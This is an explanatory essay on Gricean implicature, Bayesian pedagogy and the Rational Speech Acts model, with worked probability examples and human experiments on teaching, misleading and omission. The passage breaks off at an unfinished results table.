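# Cooperative models of teaching and communication, and whether they extend to polite, persuasive and deceptive speakers

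## Communication as inference about why something was said

Cooperative models of communication are mathematical models of how people convey more than their words literally mean. In each, a speaker knows some fact that a listener wants to know. The speaker chooses an utterance by predicting what the listener will conclude from it, and the listener interprets the utterance by inferring why the speaker chose it over the alternatives. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have built three families of these models: Bayesian pedagogy, in which a teacher picks examples for a learner; the Rational Speech Acts model (RSA), in which a speaker picks words; and a formulation that borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible. All three originally assumed that the speaker wants the listener to learn the truth.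 But people also talk to be kind, to sell things and to hide things, and researchers have since tried to cover those cases by keeping the equations and changing what the speaker wants.

### Grice and the cooperative speaker

The underlying idea comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988). Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan concludes that she isn't going, as she intended him to, although that is not what her sentence means. Grice called what Barb conveyed an implicature.

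The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry sets out his explanation, which rests on a Cooperative Principle that people contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Under its four maxims, speakers should not convey what they believe is false or have no grounds for (Quality), and they should be as informative as the conversation requires (Quantity), relevant (Relation), and clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Barb's remark about work has no obvious bearing on a party, but Alan assumes she is cooperating, so he looks for an interpretation in which she has answered him.

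The same reasoning explains how hearers interpret "some". "Some athletes smoke" is strictly true even if all of them do, but hearers take it to suggest that not all do. If the speaker believed that all athletes smoke, she could have said "all", which is just as short and tells the hearer more. She didn't, so presumably she does not believe it. "Not all" isn't part of what "some" means, since she can add "indeed, all do" without contradicting herself. It is the hearer's guess about why she chose "some", and more evidence can overturn it.

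The same argument can also support the opposite conclusion. "Only some athletes smoke" is also more informative than "some athletes smoke", and nearly as short, so a listener could infer that a speaker who didn't say "only some" must think that all athletes smoke. Formal models mostly avoid this problem because the modeller stipulates in advance which utterances the speaker could have used, and leaves out "only some". A good part of the models' precision comes from that choice.

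A different objection matters more for speakers with something to hide. Grice's hearer reasons from the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, but hearers often know that the speaker is not. *The Grice Is Right* (Berstler, 2025) gives two cases. In the first, a cryptocurrency mogul is asked whether he has ever had a bank account in Hong Kong, and he replies that his company had one there for about six months. His own lawyer takes him to mean that he never had a personal account, and believes him. In the second, a journalist who already knows that he launders money through personal accounts in Zurich asks him about Switzerland and gets the same reply. She also takes him to mean "no", but she doesn't believe he is trying to help her, so she can't have inferred his meaning from that belief.

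Berstler proposes a weaker assumption instead, that speakers aim to *appear* to aim at a cooperative exchange of information. If that is right, a listener has to work out what a cooperative speaker would have meant and, separately, decide whether this speaker is cooperative. The lawyer and the journalist agree about what a cooperative speaker would have meant but disagree about whether this speaker is cooperative.

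### Bayes' rule, surprise and softmax choice

Bayes' rule turns this kind of reasoning into arithmetic. The probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of making that observation if the hypothesis is true. Suppose Alan gives even odds on Barb coming to the party, and thinks she would say "I have to work" 40% of the time if she were staying away and 5% of the time if she were coming. Then

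P(away | "I have to work") = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

Grice's contribution lies entirely in the 40% and the 5%. These numbers are Alan's beliefs about how Barb chooses her words, not facts about the meaning of "work", and both would change if he thought she liked to tease him before turning up anyway.

The models also measure how well an utterance has informed the listener, using the logarithm of the probability the listener then assigns to the truth. The negative of this number is a standard measure of surprise. Learning that something is true gives a surprise of 0 if you were already certain of it, 0.69 (in natural logarithms) if you gave it probability 1/2, and 1.39 if you gave it 1/4. The surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If Barb is in fact staying away, her answer has reduced the surprise Alan would feel on learning this from 0.69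 to 0.12.

In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021), the speaker's utility is this log probability, called the informational utility, minus a cost for producing the utterance. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a speaker with this utility will never choose an utterance that would make a literal-minded listener rule out the truth, as long as she has any true utterance available. The logarithm therefore excludes lying without a separate rule against it, and anyone who wants to model a liar has to deal with this constraint.

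A softmax rule converts utilities into choices. The probability that the speaker picks an utterance is proportional to exp(α × its utility), where α sets how strongly she prefers the best option. Suppose one utterance would make the listener certain of the truth (utility 0) and another would leave him at even odds (utility −0.69). The speaker picks the better one half the time with α = 0, two times in three with α = 1, and sixteen times in seventeen with α = 4.

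Softmax is a relative of the Luce choice rule, which *The Intentional Selection Assumption* (Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues, 2021) summarises as choosing each option in proportion to its utility relative to the others, whatever the context. People break this rule in well-documented ways. When shoppers choosing between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one are also offered a third that is no better than the good beer and costs a lot more, nobody buys the third, but more people buy the good one. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a bigger problem. On more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, an unconstrained neural network predicted people's choices better than all the existing psychological theories. Softmax is still used in models of communication partly because it is easy to run backwards. Given a speaker's goals, it yields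 probabilities for what she will say, and an observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer what she knows or wants from what she said.

### Who chose the examples?

People can choose examples, as well as words, as evidence for someone else. Research on examples shows especially clearly that the same data support different conclusions depending on how they were selected. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) distinguish three selection processes, and an invented case shows how they differ. A room holds ten objects. Five are animals, and two of those are cats. Someone points at a cat and calls it by a word you have never heard. Does the word mean "cat" or "animal"?

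Under *weak sampling*, the person picks any of the ten objects at random and then says whether the word applies. The chance of picking that particular cat is 1/10 whichever meaning is right, so the example rules out meanings that do not fit it but does not help decide between "cat" and "animal". Under *strong sampling*, she picks at random from the things the word is true of. The chance of picking that cat is then 1/2 if the word means "cat" and 1/5 if it means "animal", which favours "cat" by 5 to 2. Three such picks, all cats, favour it by about 16 to 1. People seem to reason this way. In experiments by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum that Shafto and colleagues describe, children and adults extended a new word more broadly after one example than after three.

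In *pedagogical sampling*, a teacher purposely picks the examples that will most raise the learner's belief in the right answer. The best examples depend on which wrong answers the learner might otherwise settle on. A teacher with two examples to convey "animal" would be unlikely to point at two cats, because a cat and a goldfish would work much better. Two cats chosen by a teacher are therefore stronger evidence for "cat" than two cats drawn at random. Even infants show some sensitivity to purpose. They were surprised when a blindfolded person drew an improbable set of balls from a bin, but less surprised when the person could see what she was picking.

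A person with an agenda also chooses examples on purpose, and they can be identical to a teacher's. *Inferring the truth from deception* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2023) models both helpers and deceivers with a single parameter, α. The provider chooses a clue with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the truth, raised to the power α. This is again softmax choice, with log probability as the utility. A positive α describes a helper, zero describes someone who picks at random, and a negative α describes someone who wants the learner to miss the truth but is not allowed to state anything false.

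Participants played a guessing game in which a provider reveals points inside or outside a rectangle hidden on a 10×10 grid. If the provider is helpful, the inside points probably mark the corners, and the learner should draw tightly around them. If she means to mislead and thinks the learner trusts her, she expects him to draw tightly, so he should draw more loosely. If she knows he is suspicious, her best plan is to reveal as little information as possible, and he has to allow for that instead. On the key rounds, everyone saw the same points, and only what they had learned about the provider differed.

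In the first experiment, with 798 participants, people drew fairly tight rectangles whoever the provider was. They had understood the instructions, since more than 80% of those told in advance that the provider was working against them said afterwards that she had been unhelpful. A second experiment, with 804 new participants, revealed the true rectangle after every other round. Drawings became tighter with the helpful provider and looser with the rest, but people treated deliberately unhelpful clues much as if they were random. Among those who got no description of the provider and had to judge her from her clues alone, 47% in both experiments recognised the uninformative provider as unhelpful, but only 5% in the first and 3% in the second recognised the misleading one. Good misleading clues look helpful, which is presumably why they work. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom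 and Perfors, 2026), by the same researchers, returns to the game and concludes that people assume helpful intent until explicit feedback tells them otherwise, and even then adjust too little.

So the Bayesian learner describes what people should conclude from an adversary better than what they actually conclude. However, a task with rectangles on a grid of dots is very different from a conversation, and people may be shrewder when dealing with a salesman.

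### A seller with three units

One small example is enough to compare the models. A seller has three tested units of a product and knows how many passed. This number is the state, w. Before the seller speaks, the buyer assigns probability 1/4 to each possible value of w, which are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The seller can say only "none passed", "some passed" or "all passed".

| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
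|---|---|---|---|---|
| "none passed" | true | false | false | false |
| "some passed" | false | true | true | true |
| "all passed" | false | false | false | true |

The seller and buyer both know the table and the starting probabilities, and each knows that the other knows them. This shared knowledge is their common ground, and in most of the models it also includes the seller's goals.

The buyer hears "some passed", which literally excludes only w = 0. Grice's reasoning implies that w = 3 should also become less likely, but it does not determine how much less likely, or whether that should change if the seller works on commission. With so few words to choose from, a truthful seller has a choice only when all three units passed, because exactly one sentence is true in every other state. If only one unit passed and she wants the buyer to think that two did, she can only say "some passed"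 and hope the buyer infers two.

### Lying, misleading, persuading and being polite

There is no universally accepted definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines the traditional one, which says that a person lies when she tells someone something she believes is false, intending him to believe it is true. Under this definition, the seller who says "all passed" when one unit passed is lying. Even a true statement is a lie under this definition if the speaker believes it is false and intends to be believed, as in a story by Sartre where a prisoner under interrogation invents a hiding place for his comrade, who happens to be there.

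To mislead is to say something true in order to produce a false belief. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she was out with him the night before. Similarly, if all three units passed but the seller would rather keep them for another customer, she can say "some passed", which is true, and the buyer will conclude that at least one failed. Some philosophers would call this lying too, but the distinction matters for the models because a rule against false statements stops a seller who says something false but not one who misleads with a true statement.

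Politeness and persuasion are aims that a speaker may pursue with truths or falsehoods, whereas lying and misleading are ways of using a statement. A polite speaker cares how the listener will feel. If the buyer had built the three units himself, a considerate tester might say "some passed" when none did. That would be a white lie, which is still a lie on the traditional definition. A servant's "Madam is not at home" is different because both servant and visitor understand it to mean "not now", so it deceives nobody.

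A persuasive speaker wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion, in this case that many units passed, whether or not it is true. She need not say anything false, but a listener who knows her aim will interpret her evidence differently. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), a speaker has to show one of five sticks. If the listener expects her to show her strongest evidence, he will take a stick that only weakly supports her claim as a sign that she had nothing better, and seeing it can lower his belief in the claim.

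In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) asked 96 psychology students to pick a reply in scenarios where the speaker had a motive to hide something. In one, a man with a history of gambling comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. Students chose the plain truth 37% of the time and a misleading truth ("I won $2000 playing Poker") equally often. They changed the subject or gave some other uninformative reply 15% of the time, and lied outright only 10%. The stakes were imaginary, so the exact shares mean little, but a model that covers only honest speakers and liars would miss about half of these answers.

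Ransom and colleagues also had people play a pirate who must give a treasure hunter a hint and may not lie. The same participants chose the misleading hint far more often when they learned that the hunter expected a hint from a teammate than when the hunter expected one from an opponent. With the suspicious hunter, they more strongly favoured an uninformative hint. The pirate's aim was the same in both cases and only the pirate's belief about the hunter changed, so a model of deception needs that belief as well as a negative α.

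The simplest way to extend these models to polite, persuasive and deceptive speakers would be to change only the speaker's goals. Each goal would have a utility weight, a number for how much it counts in her choice of what to say. One weight would be for informing the listener, one for sparing his feelings, and one, usually written β, for moving him towards the conclusion she wants. The helpful seller, the flatterer, the persuader and the liar would then differ only in their weights. Can changing the weights alone produce all of these speakers, or do some need a model with a different structure?

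## How a helpful teacher chooses examples

Bayesian pedagogy has the simplest speaker of the three families, a teacher who knows which hypothesis is true and whose only aim is for the learner to believe it. She communicates by showing examples, each of which either fits a hypothesis or doesn't, so there are no word meanings to define first.

Even so, the teacher's task is circular. To pick the example that will most raise the learner's belief in the truth, she has to predict what he will conclude from each one, and that depends on how he thinks she picks examples. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman published a model of this circularity in 2008, and Shafto and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2014, with three experiments.

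### The teacher's equation and the learner's

Call the hypothesis h and the example (or set of examples) d, for data. The model is a pair of equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each line gives relative weights, which you divide by their total to get probabilities. In the first line, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to believe h. This is softmax choice with the informational utility, because exp(α × log p) equals p^α. The second line is Bayes' rule. P(h) is how strongly the learner believed h beforehand, and the probability of the observation is now the probability that this teacher would show this example.

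A teacher with a very high α always shows the single best example for the learner she imagines, so her teaching can fail if the actual learner is different. Shafto and colleagues preferred the softer rule for this reason. They also kept α at 1 throughout rather than tuning it to their results.

You can't solve either equation without the other. One method is to guess how the teacher picks examples, work out what a learner who believed that guess would infer, work out how a teacher who foresaw those inferences would pick, and repeat. When another round changes nothing, the pair has reached a fixed point, where the learner's belief about how the teacher chooses and the teacher's prediction of what the learner will infer are both correct. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this procedure is a case of Sinkhorn scaling, which alternately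 rescales the rows and columns of a table.

The opening guess matters because the equations can have several solutions, or fixed points. Suppose two categories have exactly the same members, y and z. A teacher could show y for the first category and z for the second, and a learner who expected this would understand her perfectly. The reverse convention works just as well. Showing y or z at random also solves the equations, although it teaches nothing. Shafto and colleagues start from random selection, which is what a learner would assume without a teacher, so in this example their teacher and learner never arrive at a convention.

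### Why an example she didn't show counts as evidence

Suppose category A contains only y, while category B contains y and z. The learner thinks the two categories are equally likely, and the teacher shows him y.

A teacher of A always shows y. If a teacher of B picks at random, she shows y half the time, so a learner who sees y uses Bayes' rule to give A a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. But a teacher of B can foresee that the learner would give B a probability of only 1/3 after seeing y, and would be certain of B after seeing z. With α = 1, she shows y and z in the ratio 1/3 to 1, so she shows y one time in four. A learner who knows this and sees y will give A a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. The teacher can foresee that too, and adjust her choice again.

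| Round | Chance that a teacher of B shows y | Learner's belief in A on seeing y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

After n rounds the learner's belief is 2n/(2n + 1), which approaches 1 slowly. He needs 50 rounds to be 99% sure. A choosier teacher speeds this up. With α = 2 the learner's belief reaches 10/11 in the second round, while with α = 0 it stays at 2/3.

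The y is the same in every row, and it fits A and B equally well. The rows differ in what the learner would expect to see if B were true. By the fourth row he would expect a z seven times out of eight, so seeing a y instead counts heavily against B. Under weak sampling, where the category has no influence on which object gets picked, the missing z would not be evidence either way, and his probability would stay at 1/2.

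Shafto and colleagues offer the fixed point as a description of where teachers and learners should end up, whatever mental process they use to get there. They don't claim that anyone does fifty rounds in their head, and it seems implausible that anyone does.

### Rectangles, lines and switches

The first experiment used an earlier version of the rectangle game that Alister and colleagues later used with misleading clues. When the teacher gives two points inside the rectangle, the teacher should mark opposite corners and the learner should draw tightly around them. These strategies form a fixed point because each is the best response to the other. When giving points outside the rectangle, the teacher should place them just beyond its edge. Without a teacher, a learner needs six particular points to be certain of the rectangle, and could wait a long time to get them by chance.

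Of 73 undergraduates, 18 taught first and then learned, 26 only learned from what they believed was a teacher, and 29 learned without one. None had a real partner. After the researchers adjusted for area, 87% of the teachers' inside points lay in the corners and 97% of their outside points lay close to the edge. Learners who believed they had a teacher and saw two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, but learners without a teacher did not. This difference may not come from belief alone, because the learners without a teacher chose their own points and so saw different evidence. Contrary to one prediction, when people who had not taught first were given one inside point and one outside point, they tended to keep the inside point out of the corners.

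The second experiment separated the effect of the examples from the effect of what learners believed about their source. The researchers gave 28 students 27 cards, each showing a line of a different length, and asked them to pick three that would teach someone what lengths to expect. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts, whereas random draws would mostly produce three medium ones. The researchers then showed another 84 people either a teacher's three cards or three random ones, and told them, truly or falsely, which kind they were seeing. People who believed a teacher had picked the cards generalised less broadly from them, presumably because a teacher would have shown a more extreme line if there were one. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that learners reason about how someone chose the examples.

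In the third experiment, 86 students taught or learned how three variables cause one another. Turning on one variable might turn on others, and a teacher could do this twice, with the same variable or a different one, to show a learner how they were connected. Teachers' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97. Learners had a harder task, because different causal structures could produce the same results. If a teacher turns on the first variable twice and all three come on both times, the first may cause both of the others (a common cause), or it may cause the second, which causes the third (a chain). But a teacher with a chain in mind would have turned on the second variable, to show that it turns on the third and not the first. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the examples leaned towards the common cause, more strongly than learners who thought they were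 watching someone explore.

Across the rectangles and the causal puzzles, people who had already played the teacher showed all seven effects the model predicts for learners, while those who had only learned showed four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the full reasoning is demanding, and that someone who has just chosen examples can remember her choices instead of working out what a teacher would choose. If so, the fixed point better describes learners who have practised teaching than those who haven't.

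### A toy that did more than squeak

The A/B case implies that real teaching can discourage exploration. If a toy squeaks, lights up and plays music, a teacher who knows this and wants a child to know it should show him all three. If she shows only the squeak, he should conclude that the toy does nothing else, so he has little reason to look further.

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this on 85 preschoolers in a science museum. They built a toy from coloured pipes with four functions that a child would not spot at once: a squeak, a light, musical notes and a hidden mirror. For one group, an adult announced, "I'm going to show you how my toy works," and made it squeak twice. For a second group, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For a third, she set off the squeak as if by accident, and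 for a fourth, she showed nothing. The children then played for as long as they liked.

| What the adult did | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 s | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 s | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Set off the squeak "by accident" | 133 s | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Showed nothing | 206 s | 6.2 | 1.15 |

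The second group is the most informative because these children got the same friendly lesson as the first group, so an instructive manner can't by itself explain why the first group explored less. If a teacher doesn't show a function, the model treats this as evidence that the function doesn't exist, but only if she had the chance to show it. An adult who hurries away may not have had that chance.

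A second experiment, with 64 children, looked at lessons meant for somebody else. A teacher fits her examples to what her learner already knows, so an eavesdropper should draw the same conclusions only if he knows about as much as the learner does. Children who overheard the adult teaching another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.5 found by children she taught directly. Children who overheard her teaching their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues could not rule out that these children paid less attention because the lesson was for a parent, although they learned the squeak just as well.

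Several later studies have found the same narrowing of exploration, but not all have. In Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, children aged three to seven did the task online at home, clicking on virtual toys, and the expected effect did not appear. It's hard to know whether the theory or the online task is at fault. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* contrasts demonstrating a toy with instructing a child to explore it, and reaches the conclusion in its title. The model can account for this, since a teacher who tells a child to explore hasn't implied that she has shown him everything.

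### Teachers who leave things out

The adult in the toy experiment knew about the light, the music and the mirror but did not show them. Everything she did show was true, and the children who trusted her most missed the most features. Do children hold such omissions against a teacher?

Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) found in *Sins of omission* that six- and seven-year-olds notice when a teacher leaves things out. According to the MIT News article *The whole truth*, each child first explored a toy until they knew everything it did. Some toys had four working buttons, and others looked nearly identical but had only one. A puppet then taught another puppet about the toy by demonstrating only its wind-up mechanism. Children who knew the toy had three more functions rated the teacher much lower on a 20-point scale than children who knew it had no others, although both groups had watched the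 same lesson. In a second experiment, the teacher demonstrated one function of a new toy. Six-year-olds who had caught him leaving things out before explored the new toy more widely. They no longer took his silence as evidence that the toy did nothing else, which is the right inference under the model once a teacher has proved unreliable.

Younger children find it harder to mark down a teacher who leaves things out. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, had children rate a complete teacher and an incomplete one. Six- and seven-year-olds gave the complete teacher about 15 out of 20 and the incomplete one about 8, whichever came first. Four- and five-year-olds marked the incomplete teacher down only if they had seen the complete one first. Otherwise they rated the two about the same. First rating someone who named objects correctly didn't help them, so practice at rating a helpful teacher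 didn't explain the difference. Yet when four-year-olds saw both lessons before choosing the better teacher, 23 out of 32 picked the complete one. Gweon and Asaba think that young children have trouble working out, unprompted, what the teacher could have done instead.

At four or five, children already take a teacher's silence to mean that there is nothing more to find, but they don't reliably notice when the silence has misled someone. Adults are more discerning. *Not by number alone*, which compares a Bayesian model with adults' ratings across 15 conditions, treats a good teacher as one who chooses carefully given what he knows. It also reports that adults weigh the value of the functions a teacher demonstrates as well as their number.

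### What the learner takes on trust

A missing z counts fully against B only if the teacher knows that z belongs to B, wants the learner to know it, and is free to show it. The learner must also be right to believe all this about her. If he is wrong, as in the A/B case, he counts the missing z too heavily against B.

Suppose that the teacher of B has never heard of z, or would rather the learner didn't hear of it. She always shows y, exactly as a teacher of A would, so y gives the learner no evidence and he should keep his belief in A at 1/2. A learner who applies four rounds of the equations believes A at 8/9 instead. If the truth is B, his surprise on learning it will be 2.20, compared with 0.69 if he had ignored the lesson, and further rounds increase it without limit. In the opposite mistake, a perfectly helpful teacher shows y for A and the learner thinks she picked it at random. He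 believes A at 2/3, and his surprise on learning the truth is only 0.41. Distrust does little harm here, but only because there are just two categories to tell apart. In the rectangle game, a learner who won't rely on the teacher's choices needs many more points.

Wang and colleagues proved that when teacher and learner start from slightly different beliefs, the solution shifts only slightly. The mismatch is much bigger when the teacher doesn't know about z or the learner has never considered category B. *Sampling assumptions* points out that the rectangle game practically specifies the possible answers in advance, which real lessons seldom do. Even if a teacher chooses the best examples for separating the answers she has considered, the learner may settle on one she hasn't.

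The learner in the two equations cannot discover any of this for himself, because he takes a fixed α as given. Shafto and colleagues mention, as an extension, that he might infer a teacher's α from her examples. In the A/B case that would be difficult from a single lesson, because someone hiding z and an honest teacher of A both show him a y.

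## How the Rational Speech Acts model works

The Rational Speech Acts model starts from word meanings that the speaker and listener already know, whereas a teacher who shows a learner an example relies only on the fact that it belongs to the category being taught. The speaker and listener then reason about each other much as a teacher and learner do, but they usually stop after a step or two.

### Three equations

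Michael Frank introduced the model in 2012 with Noah Goodman, Shafto's collaborator on the pedagogy model. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, set out its equations, with utterance cost as an optional refinement:

L0(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) × P(w)

S1(u | w) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(w | u) − C(u)))

L1(w | u) ∝ S1(u | w) × P(w)

L0 is the literal listener. T(u, w) is 1 if utterance u is true in state w and 0 if it is false, so he rules out the states in which the utterance is false and keeps his starting beliefs P(w) about the rest. S1, the pragmatic speaker, knows the state and makes a softmax choice among her utterances. Her utility is the informational utility, with L0 as the listener, minus a cost C(u) for long, rare or otherwise troublesome utterances. L1, the pragmatic listener, uses Bayes' rule to infer the state from how likely S1 would be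 to choose the utterance in each state.

If every utterance costs the same, the second equation reduces to the teacher's rule from the pedagogy model, with L0 in place of the learner. The third equation is the learner's rule from the same model, with S1 in place of the teacher.

### The seller says "some passed"

The seller with three tested units can say that none, some or all of them passed, and the buyer initially assigns probability 1/4 to each state. In this example, α is 1 and all costs are zero.

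A literal buyer who hears "some passed" rules out w = 0 and assigns probability 1/3 to each of the other three states. If all three passed, the seller can say "all passed", which would make him certain of the true state, or "some passed", which would leave him assigning it probability 1/3. She chooses between them in the ratio 1 to 1/3, so she says "all passed" with probability 0.75. If one or two passed, "some passed" is the only true sentence she can say.

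| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0's belief after "some passed" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| S1's chance of saying "some passed" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| L1's belief after "some passed" | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The last row comes from dividing 1, 1 and 0.25 by their total, 2.25. The pragmatic buyer therefore gives a probability of 1/9 that all three units passed, compared with the literal buyer's 1/3. This is Grice's "not all" inference, expressed as a probability. The buyer still considers one and two good units equally likely, even if the seller has only one and hopes the buyer will infer two.

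L1's belief in w = 3 after "some" depends on α and on the costs. With α = 4, the seller rarely says "some" when "all" is true, and the belief falls from 0.11 to 0.006. If α is 1 but saying "all passed" obliges her to fill in a certificate, at a cost of 1, she says "all" only 52% of the time when it is true, and the belief rises to 0.19. Listeners do seem to take such costs into account. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which people's interpretations changed with the dollar price of the alternative messages, or with how quickly the speaker could type.

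The buyer's starting beliefs also affect how he interprets "some passed". Suppose the brand is so reliable that he begins with a probability of 0.7 on w = 3 and 0.1 on each of the other values. After hearing "some passed", a literal buyer would put 0.78 on w = 3, and L1 would put 0.60. L1 has drawn the implicature, since his belief in w = 3 fell, but he still thinks that all three probably passed. Scontras and colleagues point out that the framework allows this combination. On the traditional view, as Degen (2023) describes it in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, an implicature either arises or doesn't. These figures assume that L0 has the same starting probabilities as the buyer, and Degen notes that modellers differ on whether to assume this. If L0 instead starts with equal probabilities on every value of w, L1 ends with 0.47 on w = 3.

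The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the states. With N units and an even prior, the literal buyer's belief that all passed is 1/N after "some", and the pragmatic buyer's is 1/N². The pragmatic buyer's belief is therefore 1/9 for three units and 1/16 for four. It would be 1/4 if the modeller had recorded only "none", "some but not all" and "all", with equal odds. All of these versions predict that "some" counts against "all", but how strongly it does so depends partly on the choice of states.

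### Why start with a literal listener, and why stop?

Speaker and listener face the same circularity as teacher and learner, since each reasons about the other. Goodman and Frank break the circle by starting from a literal listener, which also brings conventional meaning into the calculation. Without this listener, a seller and buyer who had swapped the meanings of "none" and "all" would satisfy the equations just as well as a pair who used the words normally. Degen describes the literal listener as a dummy component, so including it does not imply that such people exist.

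The reasoning need not stop at L1. A second speaker could predict L1's interpretations, a second listener could reason about that speaker, and so on. In the seller example, the listener's belief in w = 3 after "some" would fall from 1/9 to 1/21, 1/45 and 1/93 with each successive listener, and at the fixed point "some" would rule out "all" completely. The pedagogy model describes that fixed point. RSA usually describes the first step towards it, so it predicts a tendency where the pedagogy model predicts near certainty. In the A/B lesson, where category A contains only y and B contains y and z, L1 would give A a probability of only 3/4 on seeing y.

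Stopping the recursion early also limits the damage from misplaced trust. If all three units passed and the seller said "some" to keep them for someone else, L1's surprise on learning the truth is 2.20, whereas at the fixed point it would be infinite.

The main reason for stopping, though, is that participants in the experiments Goodman and Frank review tended to guess at random when only deeper reasoning could settle what a message meant. In a more complex task, about 15% of participants showed some sign of such reasoning.

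### What the recursion optimizes

The speaker tries to inform the listener, so it is natural to expect that each round of reasoning leaves him better informed. Several researchers had assumed so. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that the recursion maximizes something else:

G = H + α × (average utility)

The average is over the possible states and what the speaker says in each. H is the entropy of her choices, which measures how unpredictable her words are to someone who knows the state. It is zero if she always says the same thing in a given state, and highest if she picks words at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret high entropy as low effort, since choosing words precisely takes work.

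The speaker in the softmax equation maximizes G for a fixed listener, and a listener who uses Bayes' rule maximizes G for a fixed speaker. Each round of RSA does these two maximizations in turn, so G can never fall. Sinkhorn scaling alternates between two steps in the same way, which is how optimal transport comes into the study of communication.

In the seller example, more reasoning leaves the buyer better informed. His average surprise at the truth is 0.62 if he listens literally to S1 and 0.54 if he reasons as L1 does. Further rounds of reasoning bring it towards 0.35, and it can't go lower because "some" has to cover two states.

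More rounds of reasoning can also make words less informative when they fit more or less well instead of being strictly true or false. Suppose a literal listener choosing between two grey paint samples favours the darker one by 4 to 1 on hearing "dark", and the lighter one by 4 to 1 on hearing "light". Each full round of reasoning raises those odds to the power α. With α = 1.2, the odds rise from 4 to 5.3 after one round and pass 5,000 after ten. With α = 0.9, they fall to 3.5 after one round and 1.6 after ten. A speaker with α = 0.9 values informing the listener slightly less than she values not having to choose carefully. She becomes vaguer, so the listener reads less into her words, which gives her even less reason to be careful.

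Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that α = 1 is the threshold when the states are equally likely, words take no effort to produce, there are as many words as states, and every word fits every state at least a little. With strict truth conditions, the speaker usually can't end up choosing among all the words at random, because some of them would be false.

They also compared predictions at different depths of recursion with people's choices in a game about faces with hats, glasses and moustaches. RSA fitted best after one round of recursion, with α = 0.9 and a correlation of 0.98, and further rounds made the fit worse. But a similar model, in which the speaker also favours words she uses often overall, reached a correlation of 0.97 with five rounds and α = 1.2. RSA's good fit after one round is therefore weak evidence that people reason only one round deep.

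### Betting on the blue square

The model became known through an experiment in Frank and Goodman (2012), *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. For example, a speaker who may use only one word to refer to a blue square, a blue circle or a green square says "blue". She could have picked out the circle by saying "circle", so she probably means the blue square. With α = 1 and an even prior, L1 assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the circle.

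According to the *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), 745 people each completed one online trial with three such objects. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another 263 heard a word and bet on which object it meant. The remaining 276 were told that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and their bets served as the prior, a measure of how much each object stood out. Frank and Goodman fixed α at 1 and gave every word the same cost, so the model had no parameters to tune.

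The speakers' average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 and the listeners' at 0.99. Without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

Those figures support the model less strongly than they seem to, because most of the items could not test it, as Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*. In about a third of the items, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, reasoning about the speaker would not have helped. Only about 17% resembled the blue square example, where such reasoning can single out one object. Frank and Goodman also had not compared RSA with a listener who only combines literal meaning with the prior.

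Sikos and colleagues made that comparison in a new experiment with 3,374 people. RSA's correlation with listeners' choices was 0.87 and the literal model's was 0.89. Without the certain cases, the correlations fell to 0.52 and 0.61. The literal model was significantly better in both analyses.

The most informative displays contained objects such as a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. A pragmatic listener who hears either "blue" or "boot" should favour the blue boot, because a speaker could have identified the mitt by saying "mitt" and the green boot by saying "green". Two further experiments, with 1,440 and 811 people, used the same kind of display.

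| Share choosing the blue boot | on hearing "blue" | on hearing "boot" |
|---|---|---|
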